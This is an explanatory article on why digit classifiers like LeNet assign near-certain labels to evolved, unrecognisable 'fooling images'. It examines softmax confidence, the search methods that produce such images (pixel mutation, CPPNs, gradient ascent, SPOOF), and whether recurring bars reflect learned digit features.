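# Evolved fooling images for digit classifiers: genuine features or shortcuts?

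## What is a fooling image, and what does a digit classifier compute?

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) presented small greyscale images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, but that a neural network for reading handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They made the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the ones the network scores highest. The images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars.

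People usually write a 1 as a single upright stroke, so the bar may be a crude version of something true that the network has learned about the digit. It may instead be a by-product of the search, or of some quirk in the network that never matters when the input is actual handwriting. To decide whether patterns like this one are genuine features of digits, we first need to know what the network computes and what the figure of 99.99% measures.

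A fooling image is a picture that people do not recognise as any class but that a classifier assigns to one with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the images themselves to judge whether they were recognisable, and took the confidence from the network's output. Newer networks can also be fooled. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a blank canvas, changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time and kept each change that raised the confidence. This brought a digit classifier to 99.68% confidence with about a fifth of the pixels altered. Among classifiers of photographs, the same method worked even better against a transformer, a newer kind of network, than against the older convolutional ones.

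### The digits and the network

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels. The dataset's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then shifted it so that its centre of mass was in the middle of the image. Nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treat a pixel as recording little more than "ink" or "no ink".

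As a result, every MNIST image shows one whole digit, centred on a blank background. A computer represents each image as a list of 784 numbers. Only a tiny fraction of the possible lists look like handwriting, but a network trained on MNIST produces an output for all the others too.

The network in the 2015 study was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the original as the core of a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day. Nguyen and colleagues used the version supplied with Caffe, a software package for training networks. It differs from the original mainly in using rectified linear units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

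BAIR's *Training LeNet on MNIST with Caffe*, the package's own tutorial, describes the steps. The first layer slides 20 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. This gives 20 maps of 24 by 24 values. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height of the maps and discards a little information about exact position. Another round of convolution and pooling follows, then 500 units, each connected to every value in the layer below, and finally ten outputs, one for each digit.

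Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to raise the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The trained network in the 2015 study misclassified 94 of 10,000 digits, an error rate of 0.94%. This is very good by the usual standard for such systems, so poor training does not explain the fooling images.

### From logits to 99.99%

The ten outputs of the last layer are called logits. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before scores become probabilities, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function does the conversion. If the logits are $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_9$, the probability for digit $k$ is

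$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_9}}.$$

The ten results are all positive and add up to 1. Confidence in a class, here and in most of the literature, means the $p_k$ of that class.

How large a lead does 99.99% require? Suppose the nine other digits have equal logits and the logit for 1 exceeds theirs by $d$. The common factor cancels, and the formula reduces to

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 9}.$$

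Setting $p_1 = 0.9999$ gives $e^{d} = 9 \times 9{,}999 = 89{,}991$, so $d$ is about 11.4. With no lead, the confidence is 10%. A lead of 2.2 gives 50%, 4.4 gives 90% and 6.8 gives 99%. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) requires about 2.3 more. Half the full lead, 5.7, gives 97%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of the overconfidence of such classifiers to the fast-growing exponential, since modest additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

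The softmax formula depends only on differences between logits, so adding 50 to all ten leaves every probability unchanged. An image can therefore reach 99.99% as a 1 with a fairly low score for 1, as long as the scores for the other nine digits are each at least 11.4 lower. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) noticed signs of this in fooling images for a photograph classifier. Large groups of classes had unusually low activations, which shrinks the denominator of the softmax and raises the probability of the top class. A vertical bar might work partly in the same way on a digit classifier. It puts ink in the middle of the frame, where a 0 has none, so it could lower the score for 0 as well as raise the score for 1.

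A classifier like LeNet estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the image $x$, but not $p(x)$, the probability of encountering that image. A score of 99.99% for a 1 therefore means that the pixels are much stronger evidence for 1 than for any other digit, not that the image is likely to be a digit at all.

### Fooling images and adversarial perturbations

Fooling images are easy to confuse with a better-known failure. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a real image that changes the classifier's label but not the one a person would give. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the idea as an optimisation problem. Take a real image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and look for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

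$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^{784}.$$

The last condition keeps the pixels within the range from black to white. On MNIST, very small changes were enough. For two networks with two hidden layers each, the average change needed to bring accuracy to zero was about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Random noise did far less damage. With noise of standard deviation 1, more than fifteen times as strong, the digits were hardly readable and the classifier still got 51% of them right. The perturbations work because their direction is carefully chosen. (These were networks without convolutional layers, so the exact figures need not carry over to LeNet.)

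A search for a fooling image has no $x$ to stay close to. It looks for any image at all that makes $p_k$ large:

$$\text{maximise } p_k(x) \quad \text{over } x \in [0,1]^{784}.$$

An adversarial image lies close to a real digit, just across the boundary between two classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their fooling images instead lie deep inside the region the network assigns to a class, far from any training example of that class. This region can be enormous compared with the part that real handwriting occupies.

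High confidence alone does not distinguish fooling images from perturbed digits. Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST digits by up to a quarter of the black-to-white range at each pixel, which leaves them easy for people to read. One of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The important difference is that a perturbed 3 still has a correct label, while none of the ten labels is correct for a patch of static.

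A defence against perturbations does not necessarily protect a classifier against fooling images. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) examined what was then the most successful defence against perturbations and found that the defended network still classified unrecognisable images as digits with high certainty.

Fooling images have several names in the literature. Goodfellow and colleagues prefer "rubbish class examples", an older idea that covers any degenerate input a person would put in none of the categories. Schott and colleagues call them "distal adversarials" because they are far from the training data. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) lists all three terms as names for images that networks classify confidently and people cannot recognise.

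### No way to answer "none of these"

LeNet has no output for "not a digit", which is the answer a person could give when shown a patch of static. Its ten probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one digit always gets a probability of 10% or more. Bendale and Boult call this kind of network a closed-set classifier and consider this design a principal cause of fooling images.

The closed set is only part of the explanation. The softmax allows the network to give each digit 10%, which is how Schott and colleagues expect people to respond to an unrecognisable image if they had to divide their answer among the classes. But training doesn't encourage this response, because all 60,000 training images are digits, each with one correct label, and the training procedure measures error only on them. The network's output for a letter, a smudge or half a digit is therefore never directly trained.

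Digit classifiers are often confident about images that are not digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple MNIST classifier and tested it on non-digit images that had not been selected for high scores. Its average confidence in its top choice was 92% for printed characters in various typefaces, 91% for one kind of random noise, and 87% for shrunken black-and-white photographs. For real digits that it misclassified, the average was 86%.

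In the same experiments, real digits tended to score even higher. A randomly chosen test digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, and higher than a printed character about 85% of the time. Confidence therefore carries some information about whether an input is a digit, but a search that selects images for high confidence picks out the exceptions.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing answer as an eleventh label, "fooling images". Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 images from their evolutionary runs into the training set under this label, retrained the network, and ran the search again. It found new fooling images, with a median confidence of 97.42%. They repeated the cycle, adding 1,000 more images each time, until they had a fifteenth network and the eleventh class made up about a quarter of the training set. The median fell in some rounds, to as low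 as 72.52%, but for the last network it was 99.15%. Golan and colleagues later trained a different digit network on a varied set of non-digit images and also found unrecognisable pictures in which it detected digits. Training on non-digit images teaches a network to reject the kinds it has been shown, but there are many other kinds.

The designers of LeNet knew of a version of this difficulty well before anyone evolved a fooling image. A system that reads cheques has to cut a line of handwriting into separate characters, and it sometimes cuts in the wrong place. LeCun and colleagues asked whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should be labelled 1 or treated as no character. They had no easy answer, and they noted that labelling such fragments by hand would be tedious and hard to do consistently. The problem doesn't arise in MNIST because it contains only whole digits.

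Their example closely resembles the evolved bars, since the right half of many handwritten 4s is an upright stroke. A person who had to give it one of ten labels would probably say 1 and be fairly sure of it. For an image with a clean vertical bar, a high score may be a reasonable answer to a badly posed question. This reasoning does not apply to the images of pure static, which Nguyen and colleagues also evolved to a score of 99.99% and in which people can find no stroke.

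### Four readings of the bar

A pattern like the vertical bar has four possible explanations, and telling them apart requires evidence. It may be a genuine feature, a property that helps make an image a 1 and still predicts the label when conditions change. It may be a partial feature, a real piece of the digit that the network accepts without the rest. It may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in MNIST's training and test images but fails when conditions change. Or it may trigger an off-data response, meaning that it produces a high output only in images unlike any real digit and plays no part in how the network classifies real digits.

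Two of the papers already quoted interpret the recurring patterns differently. Nguyen and colleagues took them as a sign that evolution exploits discriminative features the network has learned from handwriting. A discriminative feature is any property that helps to separate one class from the others, whether or not it is enough to make something a member, so their claim fits the first three readings and excludes only the off-data response. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that plain random noise also produces confident errors, and that the geometric structure in the evolved images therefore comes from the search method and has no special power to fool the network. Their reply favours the off-data reading, or at least removes much of the reason for treating the patterns as evidence about digits. It explains well why bars appear at all, since one of the two search methods in the 2015 study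 tends to draw regular shapes whatever the target. It is less able to explain why upright bars kept turning up under the label 1.

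## How does a search find a fooling image?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the geometry in the evolved images comes from the search method. To judge that objection, we need to know which images each kind of search produces easily and how it chooses between them. Most searches for fooling images work by trial and error and need only the network's outputs. Gradient ascent also needs the network's weights to calculate how to change the image.

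### Mutating pixels

Nguyen and colleagues ran their evolutionary search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stores the image itself as 784 whole numbers from 0 to 255, one per pixel. The search fills its first images with uniform random noise. To make a new image, it copies an old one and gives each number a 10% chance of mutating, so about 78 pixels change at a time. Small changes are more common than large ones. The 10% rate halves every 1,000 generations, but the digit runs lasted only 200, so the halving affects only the long runs on photographs.

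This procedure does not tie a pixel to its neighbours. A stroke would appear only if a whole line of adjacent pixels happened to brighten together, or if each small step towards the stroke raised the network's confidence. Scattered changes are far more numerous, so if they also raise the confidence, the search will find them first. This happened on LeNet, where every run produced images with above 99.99% confidence for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and the images still looked like static.

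### One champion for each digit

An ordinary evolutionary search pursues one goal at a time. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents as a way to find the best solution of each kind rather than a single best solution overall. For digits, the kinds are the ten classes, so the algorithm keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image so far for each digit.

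The search then repeats the following steps. It picks an image from the archive at random, mutates a copy, and runs the copy through the network to get a confidence for each of the ten digits. For every digit where the copy beats the record confidence, it replaces that digit's image in the archive. If it beats no record, the search discards it.

An image that did well as one digit can therefore replace the image kept for another digit. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls this goal switching and credits it with much of the success of such algorithms, because a better line of images that developed for one digit can replace a line stuck at a poor score for another.

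Goal switching also means that the ten champions of a run may be close relatives. In the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues report that evolution repeatedly produced similar patterns for 3 and 8, and suggest that the network learned features the two digits share. Common descent could explain some of that resemblance. However, they also report, without publishing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time made no difference to their results. Independent runs are better evidence that a pattern recurs than several images from the same run.

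### Drawing from coordinates

The second encoding stores a small network, a CPPN, instead of the pixels. The CPPN takes a pixel's position $(x, y)$ and returns its grey value, and running it at all 784 positions draws the image. Each node applies one of four functions: sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear. Mutation can change the weights, the connections and the choice of functions. Every CPPN starts with no hidden nodes and gains them over time, so the search tries simple, regular images before complicated ones.

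A vertical bar is very easy to draw this way. Let $x$ run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and pass it through a single Gaussian node:

$$g(x, y) = e^{-(wx)^2}.$$

The value is highest at $x = 0$ and falls off on both sides. Because $y$ does not appear in the formula, every row is identical, so the image is a bright vertical band through the centre. The weight $w$ sets the band's width. With $w = 2$ the band is a broad glow, and with $w = 8$ it is three or four pixels wide, about as wide as a pen stroke. Using $y$ instead of $x$ gives a horizontal bar, adding a constant inside the bracket moves the bar, and a sine node repeats it across the image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes CPPNs that also take the distance from the centre as an input, which makes rings and discs just as easy to produce. The curves of a handwritten 3 would need several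 nodes with well-matched weights.

Suppose the best image so far for the digit 1 scores 30% (all figures in this example are invented). A CPPN with $w = 2$ draws the broad glow, which the network scores at 35% as a 1, so it replaces the previous best. Some cycles later, the search picks this CPPN to mutate, and the mutation raises $w$ to 8. The resulting image, a narrower bar, scores 90% and replaces its parent.

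The next mutation connects $y$ to the same node, which tilts the bar. The tilted bar scores only 60% as a 1, so the upright bar remains the champion for 1. But the tilted bar scores 25% as a 7, above the previous record of 15%, so it becomes the champion for 7. Later, a copy of it gains a node that draws a horizontal band near the top, and the score for 7 rises to 70%. The search reached this new champion for 7 through an image that first succeeded as a 1, without ever comparing an image with a real digit.

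CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Users of the website Picbreeder evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15, and they produced pictures that other people could name. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these pictures through a photograph classifier, its top label was often related to the name the user had given. The encoding alone therefore does not explain why the digit images are unrecognisable.

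The search probably produces simple images partly because it succeeds so quickly. With CPPNs, images labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence appeared after only a few generations, when the CPPNs were presumably still very small. Almost no confidence is left to gain above that level, so a more complete digit has little selective advantage over a bare one. The search therefore finds the simplest drawing that is good enough, which may be quite different from the image that best fits everything the classifier has learned about the class.

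### Following the gradient

Gradient ascent replaces random mutation with calculation. The same procedure that trains a network, backpropagation, can work out how much a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower an output. In training, the image stays fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of such methods, write the update in a form that covers most versions:

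$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the output the search tries to increase, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $r$ is a regulariser, an operation that pulls the image towards some preferred look at every step. Without regularisation, $r$ leaves the image unchanged.

The output $a$ can be the logit $z_k$ of the target class or its confidence $p_k$, and the choice affects the image. Raising a logit may raise the logits of similar classes as well. The survey's example is a search for a hartebeest that also activates the output for impala, a similar-looking antelope. Raising the logarithm of the confidence avoids this, because its gradient is

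$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}.$$

The first term adds whatever raises the target's score. The sum removes whatever raises the scores of rival classes, in proportion to each rival's current probability. If the network assigns nearly all its probability to 1 and 7, a search for 1 will mostly change the features that distinguish 1 from 7. Evolutionary searches also select for confidence, so they too favor changes that raise the target's score or lower its rivals' scores, but they find these changes by chance. All of these methods therefore tend to find discriminative features, whether or not those features together form a digit.

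In the 2015 study, Nguyen and colleagues tried gradient ascent on a photograph classifier. They started from the average training image plus a little noise and soon reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable. They then added regularisation, first by shrinking every pixel value by 1% at each step, which made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Blurring the image slightly at each step and using a smaller step size kept many classes below 99% but made some of the images clearer.

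The same pattern appears on digits. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2018) describes a gradient search on a LeNet trained on MNIST. The search raised logits rather than confidences, and it added random noise at every step so that it would move among many high-scoring images instead of stopping at the nearest one. Without regularisation, the resulting images looked like noise.

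They next subtracted a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ from the score $f(x)$, which discourages extreme pixel values. At the best image the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so

$$\nabla f(x) - \lambda x = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \nabla f(x) = \lambda x.$$

The image is then a scaled copy of the gradient. The search produced light and dark patches where extra brightness would raise or lower the score, respectively. The patches form a kind of template, and there is no reason for it to look like handwriting.

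Finally, Jiang and colleagues added a second network, a discriminator, which they trained to distinguish real MNIST digits from the search's images. As they gave it more weight, the noise disappeared and the images came to look like real digits. The classifier was the same throughout, so much of the added realism must have come from the discriminator's training on real digits.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes a similar comparison on a three-layer MNIST classifier. One search penalised distance from the average image of the class, another used a statistical model of which images are likely, and another was limited to the outputs of an image generator. The classifier labelled every resulting image with full certainty, but only the statistical model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. Montavon and colleagues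 warn that too strong a model of real images can hide a classifier's failures, while too weak a model leads to high-scoring images far from the data. An unregularised search for fooling images uses the weakest possible model, in which every image is equally likely.

### One pixel at a time

SPOOF, the one-pixel method of Gupta and colleagues, starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one random pixel (or, in a colour image, one of that pixel's three colour channels) to a random value between 0 and 1. It keeps the change only if the network's confidence in the target class rises. Each trial takes one query to the network, and the method uses no population, archive or gradient.

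On LeNet, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence with 500 queries per digit, about an eighth of what the evolutionary searches used to reach 99.99%. It changed 21.08% of the pixels, about 165 of 784, so it must have accepted roughly one random proposal in three. High-confidence images can hardly be rare or hard to find if such a crude search improves its image that often.

Gupta and colleagues also ran SPOOF and both evolutionary searches on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet is the early convolutional network from the 2015 study, ResNet-50 is a later and deeper one, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. The confidences below are medians over the 1,000 target classes, for networks that had not been retrained on fooling images.

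| Network | Search | Queries per class | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN, 2015 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 93.44% | 100% |
| AlexNet | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 98.72% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Direct, 2015 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 65.40% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 99.14% | 100% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
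| ResNet-50 | CPPN, 2015 settings | 2,000 | 51.62% | 87.00% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 81.82% | 97.12% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, 2015 settings | 8,000 | 28.67% | 81.34% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, extended | 50,000 | 79.51% | 96.44% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, 2015 settings | 2,000 | 79.48% | 93.94% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 92.41% | 99.68% | 100% |
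| ViT-B/16 | Direct, 2015 settings | 8,000 | 95.08% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.49% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 99.61% | 100% | 3.62% |

The AlexNet rows with 2015 settings reproduce the original study fairly closely. Nguyen and colleagues reported medians of 88.11% for CPPNs and 21.59% for direct encoding. In the extended runs, with about six times as many queries per class and a larger population, direct encoding rose from 25.89% to 99.91% and slightly overtook the CPPNs. This counts against reading the large gap in the original medians as a sign that AlexNet responds to regular patterns but mostly rejects static. The 2015 search stopped too early to find the static that fools AlexNet. A search's failure to find a certain kind of fooling image is therefore weak evidence that the network would reject it.

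The medians do not show how much confidence varied between classes. For SPOOF on AlexNet, the mean confidence was only 75.42%, so a minority of classes stayed well below the rest, while on ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%. Starting from a white canvas slowed the search a little, and starting from random pixels gave the worst results of the three starting images.

### Separating the network from the search

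Each search method produces images with a characteristic look. Pixel mutation gives static, SPOOF gives scattered dots on black, CPPNs give bars and repetition, and gradient ascent gives anything from noise to convincing digits, depending on the regulariser. A network can learn to detect the CPPN look. Nguyen and colleagues trained a photograph classifier to put CPPN fooling images in a separate class, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images there, which people had evolved with CPPNs for quite different reasons. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear whether a feature in such an image comes from the network, from biases built into the search, or from both.

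Both the image generator and the classifier seem to contribute to repetition in fooling images. Many of the CPPN images evolved for photograph classes repeat the same element, which is easy for a CPPN to draw. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence fell slightly in many images. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. The 2019 survey is more cautious about repeated parts in gradient-based images, because a search that changes pixels separately can add another local feature more easily than it can arrange a whole object.

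A CPPN draws upright bars as easily as horizontal ones because $x$ and $y$ play the same role in it, so the link between upright bars and the label 1 must come from the classifier. The classifier may have learned this link from handwriting, but the link could also be an accident of its particular weights or an effect of its architecture.

The easiest control is a second encoding, which the 2015 study already includes. On the same kind of network, direct encoding reached the same 99.99% confidence with no visible bars, so LeNet can be confident without a clean bar. However, these static-like images may still contain a slight excess of bright pixels along the middle, too faint to notice by eye. Averaging many of them would reveal it, because random pixels would fade to grey and consistent ones would remain. Jiang and colleagues ran a gradient search, which has no built-in preference for bars,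 on LeNet. Patterns emerged when they averaged the samples, so noise-like images for a digit can share a structure that is invisible in any one of them.

Another check is to show the images to a second network with different random starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues did this with two LeNets, and the second network gave nearly half of the CPPN images the same label as the first, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. The patterns are therefore unlikely to all be accidents of one network's weights. The test cannot rule out an effect of the architecture, because both networks had the same one.

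Running the same CPPN search against several untrained LeNets with random weights would test for that. Any single random network might happen to favour upright bars for one of its outputs, so the test should check whether the same output favours bars across networks. Untrained networks may also have logits too close together for the search to reach 99.99%, in which case the fair comparison is between the best images after the same number of generations.

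Nobody seems to have published this control for evolved digit images, but related results exist for photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) started from a photograph of a bird and used gradient ascent to push it towards several other bird classes. With trained weights, the image took on features of the target bird. When some of the network's layers were randomised, the image changed in seemingly arbitrary directions, and when more were randomised, it stopped changing because the regulariser outweighed the rest of the objective. At least in that setting, the trained weights determined what appeared. By contrast, *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) produced textures with an untrained network, and pointed out that if a visualisation works equally well without training, it reveals the architecture and not what the network has learned.

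A more precise control would be to train a LeNet on the real MNIST images with randomly assigned labels. The network would train on as much handwriting as usual, but the label 1 would no longer be associated with upright strokes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) showed that the weights of such networks still align with the main directions of variation in the images. The network could therefore still respond strongly to strokes, and its fooling images could still contain bars, but the bars should no longer favour the same label across separately shuffled networks. This control also seems to be missing from the published work on evolved digits.

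*Can AI Detect Life?* (2026) tests classifiers that try to recognise self-copying programs in artificial-life simulations, and its design could serve as a model for a fuller experiment on digits. One set of runs keeps the search fixed and varies the classifier, and another keeps the classifier fixed and varies the search. More than one kind of classifier became highly confident in false examples, though confidence rose more slowly or stayed lower with some of them. A version for digits would run two or more encodings against LeNets with trained weights, LeNets with random weights, and LeNets trained on shuffled labels. It would have to record the direction and position of any bars as well as the confidence. If upright bars were concentrated in the images evolved for the digit 1 only when the networks were trained on the correct labels, neither the search nor the architecture could explain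 the link by itself.

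## What patterns appear for each digit?

Without such controls for digits, most of the evidence about how the network contributed to the bars must come from the 2015 images. If the upright bars reflect something LeNet learned about the digit 1, other digits should also have characteristic patterns, and those patterns should recur in independent runs. A second network trained on the same handwriting should also respond to them. Nguyen and colleagues examined all three predictions, partly by eye and partly by measurement.

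### Fifty runs of evolution

Class patterns, which are visual arrangements that recur in images evolved for the same digit, appear only in the CPPN images. The directly encoded images still looked like static for every digit at generation 200, although median confidence had reached 99.99% with both encodings by then.

*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows 500 final images, one per digit from each of 50 independent CPPN runs. Images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Images labelled 3 and 8 often resemble each other. In the runs for a separate test, discussed below, the images for 2, 6 and 9 also converged on a similar design for each digit. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate these designs but do not describe them. They mention no pattern for 0, 4, 5 or 7.

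Both kinds of bar correspond to strokes that people write. Many people finish a 2 with a straight stroke along the bottom, whereas 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 curve at the bottom. LeNet can also detect roughly where a bar is, because each of its maps still has 4 by 4 positions after two rounds of convolution and pooling. That is enough to tell the lower half of an image from the upper half.

Some evidence from real handwriting suggests that a network can be sensitive to the base of a 2. Szegedy and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and looked for the test digits that most strongly activated individual hidden units. For one unit these were nearly all 2s, and they described it as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke, so it is unclear which stroke mattered. They also found that random combinations of units picked out equally coherent groups of digits, including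 a set of 2s with a loop at the lower left. The network may therefore recognize a 2 in several ways, and the flat base is only one candidate.

The descriptions of the evolved patterns also come from looking at them. Nguyen and colleagues give no count, so "tend to" could mean 30 of the 50 images or 48. A more serious problem is that they don't compare digits. CPPNs draw bars readily, so if 40 of the 50 images for 1 had an upright bar and 35 of the 50 for 4 had one too, the bar would be weak evidence of a pattern specific to 1. Someone who knows that a column of images is labelled 2 may also be more likely to notice a low bar there than in another column.

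A simple way to test whether each digit has its own pattern would be to average the images for each digit over 25 of the runs, then match every image from the other 25 runs to the average it most resembles. If the digits had no distinct patterns, about 10% of the matches would be correct. The test would not rely on human judgment or a neural network, but it would miss patterns whose position in the frame changes from run to run.

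### Discriminative, not typical

Nguyen and colleagues base their claim about discriminative features on how the search selects images. Features that are typical of a class but also common in other classes add little to the classifier's confidence, so the search does not select for them.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose that only 2s and 3s exist, that they are equally common, and that their features occur independently within each class. The log-odds for 2 after seeing a set of features $f$ are then

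$$\log \frac{p(2 \mid x)}{p(3 \mid x)} = \sum_f \log \frac{p(f \mid 2)}{p(f \mid 3)}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of 2s and 90% of 3s have a rounded top, while 80% of 2s and only 2% of 3s have a flat base. As evidence for a 2 over a 3, the rounded top contributes $\log 1 = 0$ and the flat base contributes $\log 40$, or about 3.7. A search for images confidently classified as 2 therefore gains nothing from a rounded top and a great deal from a flat base, even though the top is more typical of 2s. The evolved images for 2 have low horizontal bars and no recognisable digit, as this argument would lead one to expect.

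The argument works differently for 1, because a 1 is little more than an upright stroke. The stroke is typical of the digit and also helps distinguish it from other digits, and a clean bar on an empty background would be easy to read as a 1. Nguyen and colleagues judged the images unrecognisable, so the bars must usually appear with other marks or in a form that no pen would produce. Any extra marks may account for some of the classifier's confidence that a viewer would attribute to the bar.

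The images for 3 and 8 show how much a visible pattern can leave out. An 8 looks roughly like a 3 joined to its mirror image, so the two digits may well share features, but a shared feature cannot explain how the network tells the two images apart. If an image scores 99.99% as a 3, its probability of being an 8 is at most 0.01%, so

$$z_3 - z_8 = \log \frac{p_3}{p_8} \geq \log 9{,}999 \approx 9.2.$$

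For an image that scores 99.99% as an 8, the difference is at least as large in the opposite direction. So an image classified as a 3 and one classified as an 8, each with that score, must differ by at least 18.4 in $z_3 - z_8$, although they look much alike to a person. The common pattern might separate both digits from the other eight, but some further detail that nobody has described must separate 3 from 8. The same could be true of the bars, because a pattern that people notice in every image of a class need not be what makes the network so certain.

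### Baseballs, lizards and jaguars

Photographs offer richer examples of discriminative features, because the classes have colours and textures as well as shapes. In the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for an ImageNet classifier, the baseball has red stitching on a white background, the starfish has the animal's orange and the blue of water, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. People would not name these objects unprompted, but they can often see the connection once they know the label. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) also point out such features, including the baseball's stitches and a pattern like an armadillo's shell.

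The evolved images for different classes usually looked very different. Nguyen and colleagues thought this significant because an imperceptible change can move a photograph from one class to another, so evolution might have found one successful image and varied it invisibly for every class. The same reasoning applies to digits. The images for 1 and 2 ended up with bars in different directions, even though the ten champions in a run can descend from one another.

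Closely related classes were the exception. In one run, a single type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another type did so for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A different run produced other types of image for the same lizards and dogs. The resemblance within a run probably comes partly from common descent, as with 3 and 8. The variation between runs suggests that the classifier accepts several patterns for a class, and that chance determines which one each search finds. The digit patterns seem to recur more consistently, but a CPPN also has fewer ways to vary a 28 by 28 greyscale image.

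When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from repetitive fooling images, the network's confidence fell slightly, which is more direct evidence of which parts matter. They argued that a network that had properly learned global structure should have given the repetitive images lower scores, since a real fox has only one pair of ears.

The small size of the drop is hard to interpret because even a fall from 99.9% to 99% divides the odds by about ten. Logits would have shown how much evidence each copy supplied. The published digit results include no comparable test, such as erasing the low bar from an image labelled 2 and measuring how far its logit falls.

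The same research group soon qualified the idea that classifiers learn only what separates one class from another. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this common view with a jaguar. A network could learn to recognise the spots on its fur and ignore its four legs, because many other animals also have four legs. The researchers then generated images by gradient ascent on a photograph classifier, using better regularisers that shrank the pixel values, blurred the image, and zeroed pixels that were faint or contributed little.

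The resulting images had more overall structure. Some beetles, for instance, had parts that fitted together across more than 100 pixels. The regularisers contain no information about beetles, so that arrangement must have come largely from the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the classifier's weights encode the jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its legs. They tried 300 combinations of settings and chose the clearest images for display, so the examples don't show what a typical search produces.

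LeNet may respond to the rounded top and diagonal of a 2 even when the evolved image contains only a low bar. Evolution made no further gains once confidence reached 99.99%, which it did without those features, so the image does not prove that LeNet has learned only the low bar.

### Showing the images to a second network

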